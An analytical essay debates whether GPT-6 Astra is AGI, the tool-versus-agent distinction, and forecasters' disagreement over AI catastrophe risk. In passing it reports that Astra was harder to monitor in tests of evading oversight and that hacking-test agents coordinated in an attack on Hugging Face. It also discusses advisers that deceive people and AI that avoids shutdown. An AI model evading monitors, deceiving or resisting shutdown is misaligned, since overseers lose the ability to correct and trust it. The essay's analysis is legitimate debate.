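A week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviewed the model's results against tests researchers had proposed over the decades. It found that no test for AGI was generally accepted. Astra had done extremely well on some of the tests and poorly on others, and had not taken the rest.

GPT-6 Astra's most impressive result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple but unfamiliar games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, under which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

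ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software. But the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their reasoning between moves. That score measures the model and its software together, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is a property of a system in its surroundings.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with the more helpful software used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Counting actions comes close to what Chollet wanted to measure, because it shows how much practice in the game a player needed. But the count leaves out everything Astra learned in training. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

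Astra's other scores vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, so performance is improving quickly, although Astra still fails most of the test. Astra scored 72.6% on operating a computer and 57.9% on tasks in a programmer's command line. These percentages don't compare Astra directly with people, since a good office worker might not score 100% either.

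Astra also shouldn't get credit for what other systems do. Within days of the two men's claims, OpenAI announced its solution to the famous problem about moving fluids. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced that proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Nobody can say, because the score is impossible to calculate and has no threshold |
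| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes for one set of simple games, with helpful software; untested for most skills |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No, on present evidence |
| *Levels of AGI* | "Emerging" at least; nobody has tested "competent" across most mental tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No published score |

Astra fails the economic definition most clearly, because much valuable work is physical and Astra can't do it. Even in desk work, it fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. On the *Levels of AGI* scale, "emerging" is a safe rating for Astra because Morris and colleagues had already given it to the ChatGPT of 2023. Astra may be competent or better at most mental tasks, but a high score in mathematics can't establish that.

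In August, the month before Astra came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Astra would surely beat GPT-5's 57%. Whether it could reach 100% depends mainly on what counts as memory.

An AI system could become dangerous while still failing every definition in the table. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can attack power grids, AI that can make a pandemic virus and AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI.

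### Too late, or too early?

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before Brockman and Huang made their claims about it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He first made the case in 2023 with Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in *Scientific American*, Agüera y Arcas explains that a language model trains only to predict the next word, but that doing so requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Once a model can do it, there is no fixed limit to what people can ask it to do. Early language models did many of these things badly, but Agüera y Arcas regards that as a matter of quality rather than generality.

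This is a reasonable use of the term, and it fits the grid in *Levels of AGI*. It also makes AGI much less important. If the first chatbots that could barely hold a conversation were AGI, then AGI's arrival shows little about whether people can keep control, and nobody needs to revise a forecast because of it.

Two pioneers of AGI research, Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, think something is still missing. Bach says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. He says it would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Chollet makes the same complaint about skill gained from massive training data. Astra's success at the games doesn't answer it, because the action count leaves out any training before the game. Evolution gave people a head start too, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information,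 far less than a language model reads.

Bach's standard may be too strict, though, if the question is what AI can do to the world. A company doesn't much care how many books a system had to read to learn a job, and neither would the victim of a cyberattack. Inefficient learning matters to the dispute mainly in fields such as medicine, where new data is scarce.

Goertzel's objection, which he made to Musser after using Astra, is that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Astra's reported results in mathematics make this hard to accept as a general claim. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 246 of each other, and the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it further to 186 and improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood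 for more than 80 years. Goertzel could reply that these were improvements to known results and not new ideas, but most human mathematicians don't produce such ideas either.

The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts that test scores show general intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro before Astra's release, argues that people confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Astra's results give this view some support, since the model came close to a perfect score in research mathematics but failed most of a test of office work. But ARC Prize designed its games to be unfamiliar, so Astra must have at least some flexibility.

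### Is a notebook a memory?

Astra's makers disagree most sharply with the psychologists' checklist about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for storing long-term memories, which they tested with questions such as "Can you remind me what our grocery list is?" asked a day after the conversation. Developers compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from, or software that searches old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that the workarounds hide the lack of a memory that learns from experience and won't be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

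Brockman takes the opposite view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and treats it as a detail whether it does so by changing the model's internal settings or by writing notes on a scratchpad. He says he is surprised by how much the models can do with notes. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes through a long job and search its earlier work for anything the notes left out.

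An AI assistant that keeps good notes could pass the grocery-list test, so the two sides might score the same system's answer differently. But they also make different predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues' view implies that a model relying on notes will fall behind a human colleague on a project lasting several weeks, while Brockman's implies that it will keep up. The model would fall behind because some of what people learn on the job is hard to write down. An employer could compare the model with a human colleague over a month, which would be more useful than settling what "memory" means.

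### Whether people are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether even human beings have general intelligence. LeCun said they don't, because people are good at dealing with the physical world and with one another but poor at many other things, including chess. He argued that we seem general to ourselves only because we rarely think of the problems we couldn't begin to solve.

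Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, but a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, could invent chess, let alone play it as well as the best players do.

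LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly slow for most problems. His example was the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting those signals into two groups. A brain could learn only a vanishingly small fraction of these rules.

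The arithmetic is right, but almost all of those rules are random lists that no one would want to learn. Neither Hassabis nor LeCun was mistaken about what people can do, but they define "general" differently. Hassabis means that a system can learn the sorts of things there are to learn in our world, and LeCun means that it has no specialisation.

LeCun's usage has one advantage, which is that it discourages the assumption that human ability is a natural endpoint. Goertzel, too, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But LeCun's usage is no reason to worry less about control. Human intelligence, however specialised, was enough to give our species power over all the others, so a machine wouldn't need to be general in LeCun's sense to threaten that power.

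### Letting a judge decide

Forecasters can't wait for researchers to agree on a definition of AGI, so they often name a judge. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. For its 2026 survey, the institute made a majority of its own panel the judge. Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think in 1950 with a game in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Brockman also relies on other people's judgment, though more loosely, when he says that Astra or a model close to it will "cross most people's AGI threshold".

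Naming a judge makes it possible to score a forecast. Everyone can find out what Bostrom says, even if they disagree about whether he is right. Courts similarly settle the meaning of words like "reasonable" case by case, without an exact definition.

The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. Suppose a forecaster expects a machine in 2035 that can do any desk job, but thinks Bostrom will take five years to be convinced. She should answer 2040. Another forecaster might give the same date because she expects the machine in 2040 and thinks Bostrom will be convinced immediately. Their forecasts match even though only the first forecaster expects the machine to exist in the late 2030s.

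Judges can also change their standards or become unavailable. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to the end of the century will probably need someone to replace him as judge. A panel can replace its members, but its verdict can then depend on who has joined and who has left. If 48% of the panel thinks that AGI exists, a few resignations among the doubters could turn that share into a majority without any change in the machines.

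The institute limited these problems in 2026 by giving its panel a detailed definition, with percentages of tasks and a maximum cost. But the definition brings back some of the difficulty that the judge was supposed to remove, because no panel member can test an AI on 90% of the tasks in every desk job. Panel members will have to estimate, and those who already expect AGI soon may estimate more generously.

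Choosing judges is even harder when money is at stake. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract whose terms depended on the arrival of AGI, and in October 2025 they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any announcement of it. They have since stopped tying the terms to AGI, so Brockman could speak of an AGI era in September without contractual consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the companies had also considered treating AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be audited, but the researchers point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also make billions.

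### The moving threshold

People who think that AGI has arrived, or nearly has, often complain that critics keep moving the threshold. Musser agrees that this used to happen. Researchers redrew the line between human and machine intelligence to keep the two apart after programs beat people at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, likewise call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost".

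The critics' best reply is that the earlier tests were poor measures. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. Hofstadter had been wrong about what chess requires, so it would have been silly to keep chess as a test of general intelligence merely for consistency.

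ARC Prize's own tests provide a newer example. According to its *Results* page, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the second version of the test and 2.55% on the third. A model could therefore do well on the second version and still do very poorly at the unfamiliar games in the third. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97% on the third version, and ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

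If critics can give this reply every time, any test might be dismissed as a poor one simply because a machine has passed it. Critics should therefore say beforehand what a pass would show. ARC Prize did this when it launched the third version. It had also expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines, and it admitted that Astra had proved it wrong. Its plans for the next test are more questionable, because few people can do open-ended innovation and none can redesign their own brains. A system could fail such a test and still learn any skill that a human can.

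Marcus has faced the same complaint. He answered Huang's post within hours, saying it contained "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two had agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of abandoning the definition he had helped Hendrycks write in favour of a harder standard, closer to superintelligence.

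The dates don't support the first part of this charge. Marcus and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024, almost a year before Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition, so Marcus was returning to an old standard. The second part is fairer. Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. A system that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight, and hardly any human could do even one of them.

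The threshold can also move down. Companies that sell AI have a reason to announce AGI early, and a vague definition makes that easier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

In November 2025, ten months before Astra's release, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team wrote down what they meant by strong AGI, which protected them against anyone loosening or tightening the definition later. Astra doesn't come close to matching top humans in office work, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't yet have to give up their view, even if Brockman is right that most people will soon be willing to call something AGI.

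## Whether the dispute survives when the disputed words are dropped

Two people can agree about every task that GPT-6 Astra completes and still argue about whether it is AGI. To find out whether the dispute over control is also only about words, we can apply Chalmers's test, which is to ban a disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. We should ban "intelligence", "tool" and "normal", because both sides rely heavily on them.

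### Without "intelligence"

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay replying to them, argues that intelligence has always gone along with the power to change one's surroundings. The essay adds that power also takes courage and goals, but that a computer needs no courage, people will give it goals, and it can hire both people and other AIs.

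Without the word, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim becomes roughly "at almost every important task, people working with AI will do at least as well as AI working alone". Their critic's claim becomes "an AI that can do AI research, persuade people and plan for months can get enough power to override us". Both could be true. A bank's staff working with AI might be better at security than any AI alone, and an AI acting alone might still be good enough to rob a less careful bank.

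Part of the dispute is about more than words, because the two sides would still disagree if the disputed words were dropped. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that, given sensible precautions, if an AI with those abilities acted against people's wishes, people using other AI could stop it. Their critic wouldn't count on it.

The phrase "human ability" can also cause confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, talks past them. They had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that evolution on the African savannah never selected for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "human ability" to mean what people can do with training and tools, including AI, rather than with their brains alone. If both sides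 drop the phrase, they can still disagree, without confusion, about whether AI alone will forecast much better than a trained team with simple software.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that counting AI as part of the human side makes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim nearly true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. If a person only presses Enter to approve whatever the AI proposes, the pair does exactly as well as the AI. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Matching AI alone is little comfort if the people add nothing, because their control depends on whether they can refuse what the AI proposes.

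The abilities the critic points to differ in how much power they bring, by which Narayanan and Kapoor mean the capacity to change one's surroundings. Planning for months changes nothing until somebody carries out the plan. AI research brings more power, because an AI can't do it alone without permission to run experiments and edit the code that trains the next model. A company that automates the research therefore hands over some power with it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them. That is convincing for laws and slow clinical trials but less convincing for security software, because an AI that is good at AI research will probably be good at finding software flaws too.

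There is almost no distinction between ability and power in the case of persuasion, because someone who can talk people into acting against their own interests already has power over them. Here Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion. Their critic says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. If the critic is right about persuasion, that is a serious problem for their argument, because many of the other barriers depend on people refusing to open them.

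### Without "tool"

The argument over "tool" is older than today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, described in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

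Under Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could build an AGI that only reported its conclusions. It would have no overall aim and therefore no reason to trick anyone, and it could help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

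A reader of Karnofsky's critique immediately applied the banned-word test. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that an agent has its own goals and a tool has goals that someone else sets, then asks what this could mean for a machine, since a programmer might give both the same goal. That definition does seem to fail the test, but Karnofsky's passes, because one can still ask whether a program carries out the action it has chosen or only displays it.

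Yudkowsky replied that year that advice can be dangerous too. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people couldn't check that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to trust the advice. A system built to favour good outcomes might tell people something false to get them to carry out its plan. Building it to favour accurate explanations instead could cause other problems. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for approval, as when cars apply stability control without the driver's approval. He accepted that an advisory system might be the best design, but he thought that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

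Some people had already told Karnofsky that developers would choose agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore any safety theory MIRI produced, so the remedy was to stop such people from launching unsafe agents. This remedy works if only a few rogue developers choose agents, but much less well if ordinary customers prefer them.

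In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AIs that act on their own have advantages over AIs that only give advice. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a person's check takes up half the time needed for each decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the speed, so a firm that wants to go faster than that has to remove the person. Agents can also learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run. And since an agent can always choose just to give advice, Branwen reasons that the best agent must be at least as good as the best adviser.

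The last step is weaker than it seems because it compares performance at a task and leaves out the damage an agent might do by acting wrongly, which is the reason for wanting an adviser. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to continue. He also uses Karnofsky's own example of a map program against him. When enough drivers follow the program's directions, they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, so a program that only advises can have large effects that no driver chose.

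Branwen was right about what companies would sell. Axios reports that OpenAI designed Astra to work directly inside other software rather than just recommend what a person should do next. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other tasks, including booking a tennis court.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes a future in which people have a vast range of separate AI services, some of them superhuman, instead of one all-purpose agent. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, such as translating a book, using bounded resources in bounded time. A service may act as well as advise, so Drexler limits the scope of what a system does, whereas Karnofsky limited AI to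 giving information.

In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler explained that he avoided the term "AGI" because people who use it mean an AGI agent. He spoke instead of "comprehensive" AI services, which let him keep the idea of generality without assuming that a single agent must have it. One of these services could be developing new services, so he accepts that AI could speed up AI research enormously, but denies that this requires an agent at the centre.

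He also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is compatible with Branwen's argument about trading. A firm may have to let software choose each trade within microseconds, but it gains no such advantage from letting software decide what business to be in. But many small decisions can add up to a strategy. Branwen describes signs that the pace of American drone operations was slowly turning the human overseers into rubber stamps, although nobody had decided to remove them.

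Drexler acknowledges that services would bring ample risks. They could help malicious people, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent. He calls for more study of how to stop a set of services from behaving like an agent. The attack on Hugging Face supports his call, because agents that OpenAI had set separate hacking tests found a way to work together. They weren't services in Drexler's strict sense, since nothing effectively limited the resources they could reach. But the case shows that giving each system a limited task isn't enough to stop them from working together.

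Throughout this history, people have used "tool" in two senses. It can mean a system designed to give advice and leave the action to a person, or any system under people's control, whatever its design. A system can be a tool in one sense, both or neither.

| | People are in control | People are not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **The system only advises** | A map suggests a route and the driver ignores it | An adviser deceives people into carrying out its plan |
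| **The system acts** | A car applies stability control | Agents break into another company's computers |

The spread of agents shows that much of today's AI isn't designed as a tool. This doesn't undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they wrote most of their safety measures for systems that act. When they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", they mean that people can go on limiting, correcting and stopping it. Their critic calls the idea of AI as merely a new tool, one that people can control without technical breakthroughs, "deeply wrong". Without the word "tool", the critic is claiming that existing engineering methods will not be enough to limit, correct and stop advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe they will be, so the disagreement survives.

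Some facts about agents are relevant to the dispute. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, told reporters that as models do more on their own, "we have to be able to trust them more". Narayanan and Kapoor hope to avoid depending on that trust by restricting what an agent can access and monitoring what it does, but monitoring is less effective when a model is harder to monitor.

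### Without "normal"

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, and that they might be "completely right about diffusion". It nevertheless denies that AI is normal, because a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. Its central question is whether AI might do more than any other technology in history to transform what it means to be human.

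Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" differently. Months before this essay appeared, they had explained that they meant we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies can be sorted into normal and abnormal ones. They thought "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also decline to forecast what will follow the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than today's. They point out that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it was useful to plan for an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers.

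Without the word "normal", the critic's main claim is that AI may eventually change human life more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's is that AI will affect society through slow deployment, which gives people many chances to intervene. Someone could believe both. The two sides also overlap on policy. The critic says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but supports them by arguing that AI is abnormal. The critic also warns against slowing down defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

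The two sides still disagree about whether earlier technologies are a good precedent for AI. The critic argues that those technologies gave human minds better ways to act on the world, whereas AI can act on the world with a mind of its own, so the history of electricity may tell us little about it. The critic adds that if failed predictions of upheaval were enough to discredit new ones, nothing could ever be a bigger change than what came before. This is a fair warning against relying on the historical record alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why adoption was slow, and their explanations could hold for AI even if it is a new kind of thing, since a hospital would still have to retrain its staff to use it.

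The corresponding question about control is whether the methods that made earlier technologies manageable will work on systems that can plan around them. The two sides can debate that without using the word "normal", and they would waste less time arguing about the size of AI's effects.

### When something depends on the word

People are slow to give up words that cause confusion. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) offers an explanation. It describes "metalinguistic negotiation", in which people who seem to be arguing about the world are really arguing, often without saying so, about how best to use a word.

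Plunkett and Sundell take one example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagined a missionary and a group of cannibals. Both use "good" as a term of praise but apply it to very different people. Many philosophers have inferred from their clear disagreement that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell argue that the two sides could mean different things and still have a real disagreement over how to use the word. That disagreement is worth having because calling something "good" commends it.

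For years, a great deal of money depended on the use of "AGI". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the term through OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse once AGI arrived. A 2023 agreement reportedly introduced the $100 billion profit test, a figure that was about the most OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI.

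Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that month, Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights and continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until a panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

Even if the two companies had agreed on exactly what a new model could do, OpenAI would still have had a reason to call it AGI and Microsoft a reason to refuse. If they had stopped using the word, they would still have disagreed about whether OpenAI must keep paying. That disagreement is real, so the dispute would have passed Chalmers's test, but it is about money rather than the model. A dispute can therefore continue after the disputed word is dropped and turn out to be about something other than it seemed.

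The companies later solved the problem by replacing the term AGI with dates and a payment cap, which are much easier to apply than a definition of general intelligence. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it will keep paying Microsoft the same share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, however far OpenAI's technology advances. Microsoft's licence for models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause has ended.

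The word "normal" also has consequences, though no contract specifies them. Narayanan and Kapoor offer it partly as advice on how to treat AI, and their critic rejects it partly to convey how urgent better governance and alignment research are. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, they are negotiating over how seriously to take the danger. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, objects that accounts of this kind get the justification backwards when they have speakers negotiate a word's best use on the basis of the social role it already has. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Her point seems right here, because even if everyone agreed to call AI abnormal, they could still disagree about how much risk to accept for its benefits.

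A new dispute of this kind may be coming. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. If such an agreement depended on the word "smart", a company close to a limit would gain from any measure that put its model just below that limit, much as OpenAI once stood to gain from a generous definition of AGI.

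The companies could avoid some of this by naming abilities. They might agree, for instance, that nobody will train a system that can run AI research without people until outside testers confirm that people can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still prefer to restrict what the system can access, since they want to limit power rather than ability. Yudkowsky would doubt that testers could confirm this before the system was strong enough to resist them.

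## Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Narayanan and Yudkowsky could read the same tester's report and still disagree widely, because the conclusion a person should draw from evidence depends on what they believed before seeing it. When the 2023 collaboration ended, for example, the median sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

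Suppose both learn something that they agree is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The sceptic's odds rise from about 1:832 to about 1:83, a probability of 1.2%. The concerned participant's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%. They have seen the same evidence and agree about its strength, yet the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The table shows what happens as they learn more, assuming that each new finding is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not, even given the earlier findings.

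| Number of findings | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85 |
| 3 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 4 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 8 |

It would therefore take a lot of evidence to bring their estimates together. The sceptic would need evidence about 208 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, just to reach the 20% at which the concerned participant began. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap faster, at least in percentage points. A finding ten times more likely if no catastrophe is coming would lower the sceptic's estimate to 0.012% and the concerned participant's to 2.4%. But the concerned participant's odds would still be 208 times the sceptic's, as they are in every row of the table.

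### Where the starting points come from

One group relied on the usual slow pace of change as a precedent, and the other on the fate of other species when humans arrived. People can check comparisons like these. One concerned participant lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the arrival of modern humans had been less deadly for their relatives than the participant had thought.

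The groups also differed in what they treated as the normal outcome. Sceptics tended to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant who calls these habits of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". If each list has four items, and each item has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the first approach gives a risk of about 6% and the second about 94%.

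This apparent difference in temperament includes the factual question of how many safeguards must fail before a catastrophe can happen. All of them must fail if they back one another up, but a single failure is enough if each one depends on the others. Engineers can often find out which is true of a particular set of safeguards, for example by checking whether an AI that deceives one monitor also deceives the next.

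Beliefs about history are harder to test. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements over how technology changes. They describe the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful argument that each technology eventually levels off but the next one improves faster. Someone who believes this can accept a slowdown in any single technology, including today's language models, without changing their mind.

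Fisher and Severini ask only why people expect advanced AI to transform society, and set aside whether it would be good or bad. That limits how much they can explain about this dispute, since both groups in 2023 thought AI would probably outdo people at most mental work by 2100. They also report that Hinton once attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Even if he is right about the source of his worry, he could still be right about AI.

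### Whether equals should meet in the middle

If two people have the same information and are equally good at judging it, their disagreement seems to be evidence that one of them has made a mistake. The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends working out in their heads what each diner owes for a meal. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are usually equally reliable, each should become much less confident. Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, objects that this leaves out the bill itself. If one friend did the sum correctly, the figures support her answer, and she may not need to lower her confidence as much as the friend who made the mistake.

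Forecasters of events in 2100 can't check their answers now, as the friends can with a calculator, and this strengthens the case for moving toward each other's estimates. But it isn't obvious where the middle is. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues use elsewhere in their work, gives 1.7%. Two people who agreed to compromise could therefore still disagree by a factor of six.

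In practice hardly anyone moved that far. One sceptic doubled an estimate, but only to 0.02%, because most other participants' estimates were higher. The groups didn't regard each other as equals on this subject. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen if three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, said by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant's estimate would then drop from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's wouldn't change, and one sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

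That response is reasonable if the sceptic has good reason to distrust the researchers' judgement. The best reason would be a track record, which would have to include both groups' forecasts of the same events.

### What the near-term cruxes were worth

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into forecasting questions and measured their value in two ways.

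The "value of information" is how much one person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. Call the catastrophe U and the smaller event C:

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

Here P means probability, and KL(p, q) measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q. It equals p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the question of whether AI will show this behaviour is worth 0.0045 to her. That is about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is about 0.217. This made the question comparable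 to some of the concerned group's best questions.

The "value of discrimination" is how much closer the answer can be expected to bring two people:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once they know the answer

If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. If a question has a negative value, its answer will probably increase their disagreement.

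The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 possible pairs of participants by how much this question would help. They use the middle pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, as their example.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
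|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator finds this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if an evaluator finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no evaluator finds it | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

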